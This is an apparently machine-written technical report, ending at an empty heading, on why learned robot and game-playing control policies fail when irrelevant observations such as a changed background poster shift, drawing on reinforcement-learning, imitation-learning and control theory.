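# Why learned control policies react to irrelevant, unfamiliar observations, and what can be done about it

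## What is an irrelevant, off-distribution observation?

A learned control policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that turns what a machine senses into what it does next. Engineers build such policies to move robot arms, keep legged robots upright and steer vehicles. They mostly train them by reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves through trial and error against a numerical reward, or by imitation learning, in which it copies recorded demonstrations. In training, the policy meets only a sample of the situations it will face later, and it can fail when something irrelevant to its task changes. For example, Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026) found in *KAGE-Bench* that background changes often collapsed a standard agent's success rate in a simple video game, although the game's physics and goal were the same as in training.

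Whether a given failure is of this kind depends on what "no bearing on its task" means, and making that precise takes some vocabulary.

### The basic vocabulary

A robot arm lifts a cup from a table while a camera films the scene. A poster hangs behind the table, and one day somebody replaces it.

The standard mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action, a reward function, and a probability distribution over starting states. The state includes the arm's joint angles and speeds, the cup's position and weight, and the poster. An action is a list of motor torques, one for each joint. The reward might be one point for each time step the cup is in the air. Because the torques and positions are real numbers rather than choices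 from a short list such as "left" and "right", this is a continuous control task.

The arm's policy receives an observation, here the camera image and the joint angles, rather than the state itself. An observation may leave out parts of the state, such as the weight of the cup. A model that includes this step between state and policy is called a partially observable Markov decision process. Observations can be very large. Cherepanov and colleagues give their agents images of 128 by 128 pixels with three colour values each, or 49,152 numbers per time step.

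Write π(a | o) for the probability that policy π takes action a after observation o. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards discounted:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1.

Training searches for a policy with a high expected return, J(π), under the training conditions. Those conditions determine a probability distribution over observations, the training distribution. An observation is off-distribution if it is rare or absent there. This is a matter of degree, because with tens of thousands of real-valued inputs practically no image ever recurs exactly. An observation can also be off-distribution because it combines familiar features in a new way. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the example of a policy that is trained under varying friction at fixed gravity, and under varying gravity at fixed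 friction, and is then tested with both differing from their usual values. The policy has trained with each of these values, but never with the two together. Similarly, the arm may have been trained with a blue poster and with a cup on the right, but never with both at once.

### A definition of irrelevance

We can split the observation into two parts, o = (x, u). The task part x contains everything that matters for the lifting, namely the joint angles and the pixels that show the cup and the gripper. The remainder u is everything else, here the poster. u is irrelevant if three conditions hold.

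1. The reward does not depend on it: R(x, u, a) = R(x, a).
2. It does not influence the future of x: P(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, uₜ, aₜ) = P(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, aₜ).
3. It carries no information about the task that x lacks. If z is some quantity that matters but that the camera does not show directly, then P(z | x, u) = P(z | x), where x and u stand for everything observed so far.

The third condition is easy to overlook. A glossy poster that touches nothing might still reflect the far side of the cup, where the handle is, which would make its pixels worth attending to. But correlation alone does not make an input relevant. If the blue poster hung on the wall in exactly the training sessions where the cup stood on the left, its colour would predict the cup's position, but u would still be irrelevant because x already shows that position.

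An irrelevant u need not be outside the arm's control. The arm's own shadow on the poster moves whenever the arm does, but it makes no difference to the lifting. A colleague who reaches for the same cup is beyond the arm's control but matters a good deal. The research literature has not always separated control from relevance. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (2022) reserves the word "exogenous" for factors that evolve independently of the learner's actions and do not influence the reward. *Learning Compact Models for Planning with Exogenous Processes* (2019) uses it for variables that the agent cannot affect but that may well affect the agent through its rewards and the rest of the state. In *CausalDreamer*, Jha, Lukas and colleagues (2026) sorted the contents of a learned world model by both controllability and relevance to reward, and reported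 that a changed background stayed out of the reward-relevant groups.

When no reward is available to learn from, controllability may be the only criterion left. *CF-JEPA* (2026) describes a method that separates what the agent can control from what it cannot. By the paper's account, the method works well for stray background pixels but could not capture something that interferes with the task directly, such as an object that blocks the view of the task. Similarly, under the definition above, if the new poster curls off the wall and hangs in front of the cup, x has changed too.

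The first condition excludes some variables that the best policy can ignore. Suppose the laboratory earns a bonus whenever a sponsor's poster is on display, whatever the arm is doing. The reward then depends on u, but the best torques do not. *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves the general result that if the reward is a sum of two terms, one of which involves only variables that evolve regardless of the agent's actions, then any policy that is optimal for the remaining problem is optimal for the whole. A looser definition could include such cases, but the strict one has a practical advantage because it ensures that replacing the poster can change the return only by changing what the policy does.

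Cherepanov and colleagues prove a version of this last claim for the case in which the underlying states, transitions and rewards stay fixed and only the rendering of the states into pixels changes. Let ξ stand for one way of rendering, for example one choice of poster. Take a policy that responds to the current image alone, and average its action probabilities over all the images that rendering ξ can produce from a given state s:

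π_ξ(a | s) = ∫ π(a | o) O_ξ(do | s)

The result is a policy π_ξ defined on states, with the images averaged out. Running π on the rendered images produces the same distribution of states and actions as running π_ξ on the states, and therefore the same expected return. So changing the poster has the same effect on the outcome as keeping the old poster and installing a different controller in the arm. Any loss must come from the difference between the two controllers.

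### Three changes that are easy to confuse with it

Suppose somebody leaves the poster alone but fills the cup with sand. *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues, 2019) divides a control system into a sensing function, an actuation function and a transition function. The sand changes the transition function, because the same torques now produce a different motion. A worn motor would change the actuation function. In both cases the old actions may be wrong, so a policy should get no credit for repeating them. A new camera changes the sensing function, which seems closer to the poster case, but it usually changes the pixels of the cup too.

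If somebody moves the cup to a corner of the table where it never stood in training, the observation is off-distribution, but the change is relevant because the arm has to respond to it. A policy that discarded everything unfamiliar would correctly ignore the poster, but it would also miss the cup's new position, so unfamiliarity cannot serve as a test of irrelevance.

An irrelevant change can also be pixel noise added deliberately to make the policy fail. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas et al., 2024) describes the usual attack, in which the attacker starts from an observation o and looks for an altered o′ that changes the network's output as much as possible while keeping ‖o − o′‖ ≤ ε. An attacker with access to the network can use its gradients to compute which way to push each pixel. The alteration may be too slight for a person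 to notice, and it can spread over the whole image, including the cup. A new poster, by contrast, makes a large, visible change to one region, and nobody chose it to defeat the policy. Neither the noise nor the poster moves the cup, so the correct action stays the same, but a defence that assumes a small ε gives no assurance about a change far larger than ε. An opponent can also cause large, visible changes, as when another agent learns to move its body in ways that make its rival fail, which researchers call an adversarial policy.

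Tests often mix these cases. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists 55 environments, of which 34 vary more than one of the starting state, the dynamics, the appearance and the reward. Only ten vary the appearance alone. If a policy's return drops in one of the mixed environments, the drop does not show which change caused it.

### Robustness as a small gap

The usual measure of such a drop is the generalisation gap, the expected return under training conditions minus the expected return under test conditions. For irrelevant inputs the test has to hold everything about x fixed (starting positions, physics, reward) and change only the distribution of u:

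gap(π) = J(π; training u) − J(π; test u)

In the rest of this report, a policy is robust to irrelevant change if this gap is small. The gap can also be measured with success rates instead of returns. For example, an arm that lifts the cup in 95 of 100 trials with the old poster and in 60 of 100 with new ones has a gap of 35 percentage points.

The gap means little unless the level of performance is reported with it. A policy that acts at random will probably have a gap of zero, according to the survey, because it does no worse in the test than in training. Cherepanov and colleagues add that return can hide how a policy fails. Under several of their visual changes, the agent kept moving forward but no longer completed the level. An average over many posters can also hide one poster with which the arm always fails.

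Robustness in this sense is weaker than invariance, where the policy's action does not change when u does. If u is irrelevant, a policy that is invariant to it has a gap of zero, but a policy can have a gap of zero without being invariant. For example, an arm may take a slightly different path to the cup when the poster changes and still lift the cup every time, which would be good enough for most purposes.

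### When nobody has said what matters

So far the split into x and u has come from a person who knows that the job is to lift the cup. A learner has only its data, and Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* gives an example where the data are not enough. A robot learns to make coffee on a counter that holds only mugs and ingredients throughout training. After deployment, there is a vase on the counter. Breaking it might be bad, good, or inconsequential, and the robot's experience is consistent with all three.

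Whether an observation is irrelevant depends on the task, and a learner may have no way to infer it. Let R₁ reward only coffee, and let R₂ be the same function minus a large penalty if a vase breaks. There was never a vase in training, so R₁ and R₂ assigned the same reward to every step. The vase is part of u under R₁, provided that it is out of the robot's path and doesn't affect the coffee, but it is part of x under R₂. Neither more training on the same empty counter nor a better learning algorithm would separate the two reward functions, because the data contains no evidence that distinguishes them.

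Plaut sees the same ambiguity in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent must reach a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, and the trained agent collected it about 95% of the time. When researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the right-hand wall. Training had rewarded reaching the coin and reaching the wall equally, so the agent had no way to learn which of the two was irrelevant.

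Plaut accepts that putting vases in the training data would deal with vases, but answers that no training set can cover every object a robot may meet, some of which will not exist until after training. A better reply than adding vases is that a learner can start with some prior knowledge. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) observe that a random change to an environment that people have arranged to their liking is more likely to be very bad than very good, and they suggest giving an agent that belief as a prior. A robot with this prior would steer around the vase. The prior is a sensible default, and it weakens the suggestion that the three possibilities are on a par, but it works by supplying information that the training data lacked. It also offers little guidance on the many unfamiliar things that a robot can neither break nor disturb but might still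 need to take into account.

Whether an observation is irrelevant can depend on what a particular user wants. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) describes a household robot that has handled ceramic and metal mugs at the factory and is now told "get my mug" by someone whose mug is made of glass. The material is irrelevant if the owner regards any mug as a mug, but if the owner thinks of the glass object as a cup, the material determines whether the robot should fetch it. In one of the paper's simulated tasks, the goal object changes colour after training, which matters only if the user wants the agent to go to the yellow goal rather than to any goal. A second object matters only when it stands in the way. These cases can't be distinguished by looking at the object itself or at how unusual it appears, and Peng and colleagues conclude that the designer has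 to ask the user.

### Distributional shift as a safety problem

About a decade ago, AI safety researchers took up the broader problem of any difference between training and deployment. Amodei and colleagues listed "robustness to distributional shift" among five practical research problems about accidents. They wrote p₀ for the training distribution and p* for the deployment distribution. They wanted a system to often perform well on p*, and to recognise when it was performing badly so that it could act conservatively or ask a person. They worried that a model far from its training data may be both wrong and confident, and so give no warning. In their example, a cleaning robot trained on factory floors uses the same harsh chemicals in an office, or washes an office pet with soap, having never encountered one before.

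"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also uses a vase as an example, but makes a different point from Plaut's. A robot knocks the vase over because it stands between the robot and its goal, and the designer forgot to penalise breakage. Amodei and colleagues classified this accident as a problem of wrong objectives. They put distributional shift in a separate group, in which the objective is correct but the training data is insufficient or badly chosen.

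A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) made this division formal. Each of its small test environments has a reward function, which the agent observes, and a hidden performance function, which records what the designers want. If the two differ, the environment poses a specification problem. If they are identical and the agent still does badly, the problem is one of robustness, a category that includes distributional shift. The paper's example of distributional shift is a grid in which the agent must cross a lake of lava by a bridge, earning 50 points for reaching the goal and losing one point per step. In the test, the bridge moves by one cell. After a million training steps on the original layout, two standard learning algorithms scored on average −72.5 and −78.5 in the test. Some agents ran straight into the lava, and others pushed against the same wall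 until the episode ended.

The position of a lava lake is highly relevant to an agent that has to cross it, so this experiment resembles the moved cup, not the poster. The early safety researchers did not separate the two cases and had little reason to for their purposes. Leike and colleagues also argued that robustness problems are in one respect the milder kind, because a more robust agent would collect more reward, which gives the agent an incentive to improve. That incentive could not help in the lava world, because the agents never trained with the bridge in its new place.

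Plaut's vase can fall on either side of the division depending on the reward function, even though the robot's training data are identical either way. If the designers included a penalty for breakage but never put a vase on the training counter, reward and performance agree, and a broken vase is a failure of robustness. If they never thought of the penalty, it is a failure of specification.

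## Would an optimal policy ignore it, and can training deliver one?

Suppose the designers have written the right reward function, and the poster behind the cup is irrelevant under it. One definition of "optimal" requires a policy to lift the cup whatever hangs on the wall, but training aims at another definition that doesn't require this.

### Optimal everywhere or optimal on average

A policy is optimal everywhere if no other policy has a higher expected return from any state. Such policies exist, at least in finite problems. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, cite a 1959 theorem by Bellman and Dreyfus that a single policy can be best from every starting state. The arm would therefore not have to succeed less often with the blue poster to succeed with a green one.

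Let Q*(x, u, a) be the expected return if the arm takes action a now and acts optimally afterwards. If neither the reward nor the future of x depends on u, then Q*(x, u, a) = Q*(x, a), and the same torques are optimal whether the poster is blue or green. A policy that is optimal everywhere therefore has a generalisation gap of zero when only the poster changes. It need not be invariant, because it may still use the poster's colour to choose between two equally good grasps.

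Training searches for a high J(π), which is an average over the training distribution. The performance difference lemma, a standard result that Agarwal and colleagues use throughout, shows what this average leaves out. Write V*(s) for the best expected return from state s. Then

J(π*) − J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[V*(s) − Q*(s, a)],

where the expectation runs over the states that π visits in training and the actions it takes there. The difference in brackets is the price of a single action, the return that the arm forgoes by taking a rather than the best action.

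If the laboratory had only a blue poster, the states with a green poster have no weight in this expectation. An arm that lifts the cup in front of a blue poster but throws it across the room in front of a green one then has the same J as an arm that always lifts the cup, and both are optimal on average. Even if the green poster hung there in one training episode out of 10,000, throwing the cup in those episodes would lower J by only about a ten-thousandth of the achievable return, which would be hard to detect in noisy estimates of J. The arm that throws the cup would fail every trial in a test with only green posters.

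Real networks process both posters with the same weights, so their response to a green one is not arbitrary. But that response depends on how training treats inputs that never varied, not on optimality.

### Ten cells per dimension

One way to get a policy that is optimal everywhere is to compute the best action for every state. In continuous time, the optimal value function satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation:

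βV*(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + f(s, a) · ∇V*(s)]

Here β is the discount rate, f(s, a) is the speed and direction in which the state moves, and ∇V* is the slope of the value function. In *Continuous-Time Fitted Value Iteration for Robust Policies*, Lutter, Belousov and colleagues (2021) describe the equation as a necessary and sufficient condition for optimality. They note that the classical approach solves it on a grid of states.

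A grid with ten cells per dimension has 10^d cells in d dimensions. A pendulum, with one angle and one speed, needs 100 cells. An arm with six joints has six angles and six speeds, so it needs 10¹² cells, not counting any dimensions for the cup. If every number in the 128-by-128 colour images from the previous section counted as a dimension, the grid would have 10^49,152 cells. This growth is the curse of dimensionality, and irrelevant inputs contribute to it as much as relevant ones. Unless somebody specifies in advance that the poster's brightness does not matter, including it multiplies the solver's work by ten.

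Lutter and colleagues avoid the grid by fitting a neural network to V* at sampled states. They assume that the action enters the equations of motion linearly and that the reward splits into a state term and an action cost, so they can write the best action as a formula. They report that the method finds the optimal policy for a cart that balances a pole and for a pendulum mounted on a rotating arm, each of which has only four state variables. But there is no general guarantee that the network is accurate at states far from the samples, so the original difficulty remains for a policy that takes in camera images.

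### Where gradient methods provably reach the optimum

Policy-gradient methods estimate how J would change with each of the policy's weights, then move the weights a small step in the direction that increases J, without trying to cover the state space. Because J is not concave in the weights, this process could in principle stop at a local maximum below the global one. Researchers have proved that this does not happen in two well-studied settings.

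In one of them, there are finitely many states and actions, and the policy is a table with separate entries for each state. Agarwal and colleagues show that gradient ascent with exact gradients and small enough steps converges to the best possible return from every state, provided that training episodes start in every state with positive probability. They leave open what happens without this condition. For the arm, the table would have a row for each combination of cup position and poster, and training would have to include every combination. The gradient for a row is proportional to how often the policy visits that state, so the rows for a poster that never appears in training keep their initial values.

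Their bounds also show what partial coverage costs. For one version of the algorithm, the number of steps that guarantees a given accuracy is proportional to D², where

D = max over s of d(s)/μ(s).

Here d(s) is the share of time that an optimal policy would spend in state s after deployment, and μ(s) is the probability that a training episode starts there. Suppose the arm will always face a green poster after deployment. If one training episode in a thousand starts with a green poster, D is a thousand times larger than if they all do, and the bound on the number of steps is a million times larger. If none does, D is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. The bound is an upper limit, so actual training may take far fewer steps. But Agarwal and colleagues also prove that methods of this type cannot avoid some dependence on how well the starting states cover the states an optimal policy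 would visit.

The other setting is the linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR, which is the simplest standard problem in continuous control. The next state is a linear function of the current state and action, s′ = As + Ba, and each step costs sᵀQs + aᵀRa. The optimal action is a linear function of the state, a = −K*s. Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, prove that gradient descent on the matrix K reaches K*. This is not obvious, because the expected cost C(K) is not convex. In their counterexample, two controllers each have a finite cost, while the controller halfway between them is unstable and has an infinite one. The proof relies on a property called gradient domination:

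C(K) − C(K*) ≤ λ‖∇C(K)‖²

The cost is optimal wherever its slope is zero, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum. This result requires an initial K that stabilises the system and starting states that vary in every direction. It also holds when the learner has no access to A and B and estimates the slope from simulated runs. *Policy Gradient Converges to the Globally Optimal Policy for Nearly Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (2023) extends the result to systems close to this form.

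We can put the poster into an LQR problem by adding its brightness to the state. Suppose the brightness fades by itself, doesn't affect the arm, and has a separate cost, like the sponsor's bonus in the previous section. The optimal K* then has zeros in the brightness column, so the optimal controller's actions don't depend on brightness. Gradient descent will find those zeros if the brightness varies across the starting states. As that variation shrinks, λ grows without limit. If the brightness is always zero in training, its column in K doesn't affect the cost, and the theorem no longer applies.

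In both settings, then, the proof that training finds a policy that is optimal everywhere assumes that training has varied the poster.

### What is left for neural networks

For a general neural network, according to Agarwal and colleagues, the "folklore" guarantee is only that gradient methods converge to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. The gradient can also be nearly zero very far from the optimum. Their example is a chain of states with a reward only at the far end, and a policy that picks the right action less than a quarter of the time in every state. For a chain of 602 states, their formula gives a gradient below 10⁻⁷¹, while the policy's return is at least 75 below the optimum, with a reward of 1 for each step at the end. These are exact gradients, so collecting more data would not help. Algorithms that explore systematically can solve the chain efficiently, so the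 failure comes from following the gradient rather than from the task itself.

To learn how often this happens to robots, rather than in artificial chains, researchers have plotted return landscapes, which show how the return changes with a policy's weights. *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022) describes one for a simulated humanoid on a 1,000-step task, made by varying a single weight of a trained network. The paper gives two reasons to expect an irregular landscape: each step combines non-linear physics with a non-linear policy, and the task repeats this for a thousand steps. Simulators also commonly end an episode when the humanoid falls, so a tiny change in a weight can make the return jump.

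*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) reported more favourable results on a similar task. It compared two ways of making a humanoid walk, one that optimises the sequence of movements directly and one that trains a network with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. The network's optimisation landscape was closer to convex and to having a single peak than the one for direct optimisation. It hardly changed when the task became longer, and ending episodes early removed local optima.

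These findings conflict less than they appear to. "Accelerated Policy Learning" studies methods that compute gradients by differentiating through the simulator. A jump in the return is a serious obstacle for those methods, but the paper accepts that early termination works well for methods that only sample returns. *Model-Driven Policy Optimization in Differentiable Simulators via Stochastic Exploration* (2026) also suggests that the choice of method matters. In simulated heating, power-generation and reservoir problems, gradient-based planning without noise improved quickly and then levelled off, which the paper attributes to getting trapped in poor regions, and adding noise to the search helped.

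Policies that solve the same task can also differ in how well they tolerate changes to their weights. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) measured how far a policy's weights can be perturbed before it can no longer do its task. Policies from evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and move towards the better ones, tolerated perturbations 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as policies from PPO did, depending on the threshold. The tasks were small control problems and grid worlds. Tolerance to changed weights is not the same as tolerance to changed observations, but the comparison shows that a high return leaves much about a policy undetermined.

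### Small errors that grow

Imitation learning, in which the learner copies an expert by ordinary supervised learning, may not avoid these problems. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner can fit the demonstrations well and still behave badly, even under conditions that look very favourable. The expert is deterministic and its actions vary smoothly with the state. The system is stable with or without the expert in control, meaning that the effect of a push dies away exponentially fast. The learner receives n demonstrations of H steps each, does not know the dynamics, and cannot practise or ask for more demonstrations.

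They construct a family of such problems in which a learner can bring its error on the expert's own states down to a multiple of n^(−s/k). Here k is the number of inputs on which the hard part of the expert's behaviour depends, and s measures how smooth that behaviour is. When the learner's policy is also smooth and either deterministic or subject only to noise that does not depend on the state, its error in execution on some problem in the family is at least a constant times

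1.05^H · n^(−s/k),

up to a cap that depends on how sharply the policy can bend. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. It does not matter how the learner uses the data, so the bound also covers reinforcement learning from a fixed set of recordings.

The other factor is a lower bound on the number of samples, which brings back the curse of dimensionality. With k = 12 and s = 2, reducing n^(−s/k) by a factor of ten takes a million times as many demonstrations. Smoothness means that far fewer demonstrations are needed than to fill a grid, but the number still grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

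The exponential growth in H comes from a direction of movement that the demonstrations never show. Simchowitz and colleagues build two systems, each with its own expert, that look identical in the demonstrations. Suppose the learner copies the expert in the direction that the demonstrations do show, and let c be its response in the other one. Each time step then multiplies a deviation in that other direction by

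1 + δ + c in one system, and by c − 1 + δ/4 in the other,

where δ is a small positive constant. The two multipliers are 2 + ¾δ apart, so they cannot both lie between −1 and 1. Whatever c is, the deviation grows exponentially in at least one of the systems, and the learner has no way to find out which one it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate the expert. Copying the expert cancels a link between the two directions that had kept one of the systems stable.

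In experiments on a system of this kind, as training continued, policies trained by ordinary imitation had higher error when executed, but lower error on held-out demonstrations. Random actions did better than every learned policy.

Some policies are not of the simple type that the bound covers, so it does not limit them. A policy that has memory can infer from the first steps which system it is in and correct itself. A diffusion policy, which produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random start, did better than ordinary imitation in the experiments. Action chunking did better still. With chunking, the policy chooses four or eight actions at a time and carries them out without observing the state in between. The system is stable on its own, so deviations fade during each chunk.

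Better data also helps. If the expert's states are spread out enough in all directions, for example because someone added noise to the expert's actions, the execution error of ordinary imitation grows only polynomially with the horizon H. But if the system is unstable without control and has enough dimensions, the error grows by a factor of 2^H, and no type of policy can avoid this without more informative data.

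These are worst-case results about learners that cannot practise, and the missing direction in them is relevant to the task, so they resemble the case of the moved cup more than that of the poster. Still, a new poster could start the same process. If the changed pixels alter the torques even slightly, the arm leaves the path that the demonstrations covered. It is then in states that are unfamiliar in ways that matter to the task, and a small error caused by an irrelevant input can become a large one.

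### Optimal and still fragile

A policy that is optimal everywhere can safely ignore the poster, but optimal policies are not always robust. The control theorist John Doyle published the standard counterexample in 1978. It uses the LQR problem, except that the controller receives only noisy measurements of part of the state. The optimal controller for this problem, called the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller, estimates the state and then acts on the estimate as if it were the true state.

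Venkataraman and Seiler, in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, recompute Doyle's example in discrete time and find how far the motor's strength can differ from its assumed value before the system becomes unstable. The optimal controller tolerates strengths between 0.9802 and 1.0007 times the assumed value, so a motor that is 0.1% too strong destabilises the system. Controllers that observe the full state, as in ordinary LQR, have provably good margins.

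Learning by trial and error also produces a fragile controller. Venkataraman and Seiler sampled 100,000 controllers at random and kept the best, whose cost was 8% above the optimum. It tolerated factors between 0.9626 and 1.0059, which is slightly better than the optimal controller but still useless in practice. With more samples the search approaches the optimal controller, so on this problem better training narrows the margins. Stronger random disturbances to the system narrow them too. Randomly varying the strength of the motor by up to 50% during training did help. More variation widened the margins but also raised the cost.

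Doyle's example does not contradict the claim about the poster, because a stronger motor is a relevant change: it alters the effect of every action. The example shows that a controller can be optimal for the conditions its designers assumed and still have almost no tolerance for any others.

Partial observation can also make the poster itself relevant. In the earlier case, the poster was blue exactly when the cup stood on the left. If the camera is too blurred to show clearly where the cup is, the poster's colour helps locate it, and the best policy for the training conditions uses that colour. If somebody then changes the poster without moving the cup, the arm will reach for the wrong place because it relies on a cue that was optimal to use in training.

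### Acting well without knowing the environment

Ghosh, Rahme and Kumar (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, argue that a learner with limited training is always in this position, even if its sensors show the full state. It cannot observe which environment it is in, because several environments are consistent with its training experience and differ in situations it has not met. To generalise well, the learner has to treat the problem as a partially observable one, which Ghosh and colleagues call an epistemic POMDP because the hidden part is a gap in the learner's knowledge. The goal is then a policy with a high average return across the environments that remain possible, weighted by their probability.

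Such a policy can behave differently from one that is only optimal in training. Suppose glare hides the cup's handle, which could be on the left or right. In each training environment the handle was visible, and the optimal policy went straight for it. With the glare, a sensible policy tries one side and, if the gripper closes on nothing, tries the other. A policy that maps each image to a fixed action may repeat the failed grasp indefinitely, because the first attempt always worked in training and the policy never needed to learn a second.

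The same reasoning applies when the learner does not know which of two inputs matters. In CoinRun, an agent that treated both the coin and the right-hand wall as possible goals would collect the coin wherever it was and then continue to the wall. In the training levels, this cautious agent would do no better or worse than one that ignored the coin, so maximising the training return could produce either. But the cautious agent would do better on average over the possible environments.

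Ghosh and colleagues propose an approximate solution that uses an ensemble, meaning several learned models in place of one. They report significant gains over existing methods on Procgen, a collection of video games with randomly generated levels. Agents in these games choose from a short list of actions, so the result is only indirect evidence about continuous control. An ensemble also indicates uncertainty only where its members' outputs differ. If every member had learned to run to the wall, their outputs would match, and the ensemble would make the same mistake as a single agent with the same confidence.

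## What does training do to inputs that never mattered?

The proofs that gradient descent finds an optimal controller apply only if the poster varies during training. If it never varies, the policy still has weights connecting the poster's pixels to the motors, and the arm's response to a new poster depends on those weights. We can see what happens to them in a system small enough to solve by hand.

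### Inputs that stay constant

Let x be the gripper's distance from its target along a line, and let each action shift the gripper directly:

x′ = x + a

The policy is linear. Besides x, it receives a list u of d numbers that describe the background:

a = −0.5x + w·u

A gain of 0.5 on x minimizes the sum of x² + 2a² over all time steps. The background weights w start as random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation 0.01, because neural networks usually start with small random weights. The background never changes in training, so u, its difference from its usual appearance, is always 0.

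The weight wᵢ affects the cost only through the action, and ∂a/∂wᵢ = uᵢ, which is zero at every step. The gradient for w is therefore exactly zero, so w keeps its random starting values however long training lasts.

After deployment, a new background sets each uᵢ to +1 or −1 and then stays fixed, so the policy adds the same error, e = w·u, to every action. This error is a sum of d independent random terms that partly cancel, so its typical size is 0.01√d, which is 0.1 for 100 inputs and 1 for 10,000. The gripper follows x′ = 0.5x + e and settles at x = 2e, where the correction −0.5x exactly offsets the error. With 10,000 background inputs, it typically settles about two units from the target.

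If an adversary gives each uᵢ the same sign as wᵢ, the inputs' contributions to the error all add up instead of partly cancelling. The average size of a weight is about 0.008, so the error is about 0.008d, or 0.8 for 100 inputs and 80 for 10,000, even though no single input is larger than before. The ratio of this error to the typical one grows with √d, from 8 to 80 in these two cases.

The result is nearly the same if the background is constant but not zero. If u equals some fixed u₀ in training, a non-zero w·u₀ would constantly push the gripper off target, so training corrects that one combination of weights but does not change w in the other d − 1 directions. Training with m different backgrounds constrains at most m directions.

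### Inputs that copy the state

The example leaves out weight decay, a common technique that multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 after each training step. Since w has no gradient, nothing opposes the shrinkage. With a factor of 0.9999, less than 1% of w is left after 50,000 steps. Removing w doesn't affect the policy's behavior in training. A designer could also start these weights at zero. So the example by itself is a weak argument that learned policies have to be fragile.

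Weight decay does not help, however, if the irrelevant inputs moved together with x. Suppose that a monitor behind the arm displays the gripper's position in four places, so that four of the inputs are copies of x. They are irrelevant under the definition used so far, because x already contains everything they show. In training, the policy's action is

a = −(k₀x + k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k₃u₃ + k₄u₄) = −(k₀ + k₁ + k₂ + k₃ + k₄)x

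and the cost depends only on the sum of the five gains, which should be 0.5. Weight decay favours the solution with the smallest sum of squares. This is an even split, with a gain of 0.1 on each input and a sum of squares of 0.05, compared with 0.25 if the whole gain is on x. Even a policy that began with the whole gain on x would drift to the even split.

Now the monitor freezes at some value c. The gripper follows

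x′ = 0.9x − 0.4c

and settles at x = −4c. If the monitor froze at one centimetre, the gripper ends up four centimetres away on the other side of the target. With n copies it settles at −nc.

Plain gradient descent from small starting weights produces nearly the same split, because all five gains receive the same gradient. Weight decay removes inputs that did nothing in training, but these copies were as useful there as x. The learner needs data in which the copies differ from x to tell them apart.

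### A thousand redundant inputs

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, studied a larger version of this problem. They use "observational overfitting" for a policy that fits features of its observations that are irrelevant to the underlying dynamics. Their simplest test is an LQR problem with several "levels". The dynamics and costs are the same in every level, but the observation of the state s has two parts:

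o = (W_c s, W_θ s)

The first part has 100 numbers, and its matrix W_c is the same in all levels. The second part has 1,000 numbers, and each level has its own randomly drawn W_θ. Song and colleagues call these the signal and noise dimensions. Within a level, W_θ is fixed, so the noise encodes the state a second time, like the monitor behind the arm, rather than varying randomly from one moment to the next.

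Let a = Ps be the optimal controller for the state. In a single level, the policy

K = [α P W_cᵀ, (1 − α) P W_θᵀ]

takes the optimal actions for every value of α. In a new level with a different W_θ, only α = 1 still works.

Song and colleagues analysed a one-step problem to find out which of these solutions gradient descent reaches. The state moves from s to s + a, and the cost is half the squared length of the new state. Let n be the dimension of the state and p the number of noise inputs. The gradient points only in directions that occur in the training observations, and a single level supplies at most n of the n + p directions. Gradient descent therefore leaves any part of the starting weights in the other directions unchanged, as happened with w in the first example.

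Starting from zero avoids this problem but not the other one. Gradient descent then reaches the solution with the smallest weights, which after training on m levels puts only m/(m + 1) of the correct gain on the signal. With one level, half of the gain is on the noise. For levels whose noise matrices are mutually orthogonal, the expected cost in a new level is

n/(2(m + 1)²) · (1 + nm/p)

plus a term for the leftover starting weights. Doing nothing costs n/2. With many noise inputs, training on one level therefore brings the test cost down to about a quarter of the cost of doing nothing, and training on ten levels to about 1%. The leftover term can be much larger. For a ten-dimensional state, 1,000 noise inputs and ten levels, starting weights with a standard deviation of 1 add 50 to the test cost, ten times the cost of doing nothing. With a standard deviation of 0.01 they add only 0.005.

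In the full LQR problem, which has no last step, Song and colleagues measured the generalisation gap but did not derive it. In this one family of problems, the gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of noise dimensions. This resembles the 0.01√d of the first example, but the cause must be different. In that example, each additional input increased the total size of the change, whereas the matrices W_θ keep the total size of the noise fixed in any number of dimensions. The one-step formula also shows no such growth. Song and colleagues suggest that the non-convex cost of the full problem leads gradient descent to worse solutions.

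They also tried overparameterisation, giving a model more weights than it needs, by replacing the matrix K with a product of several matrices, K₀K₁…K_j. A product of matrices is still a matrix, so the policy could not represent any new functions, yet the gap shrank as they added layers or made them wider. The final K also had smaller weights. Formulas from supervised learning that predict the gap from the size of the weights mostly failed here.

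### From linear policies to deep networks

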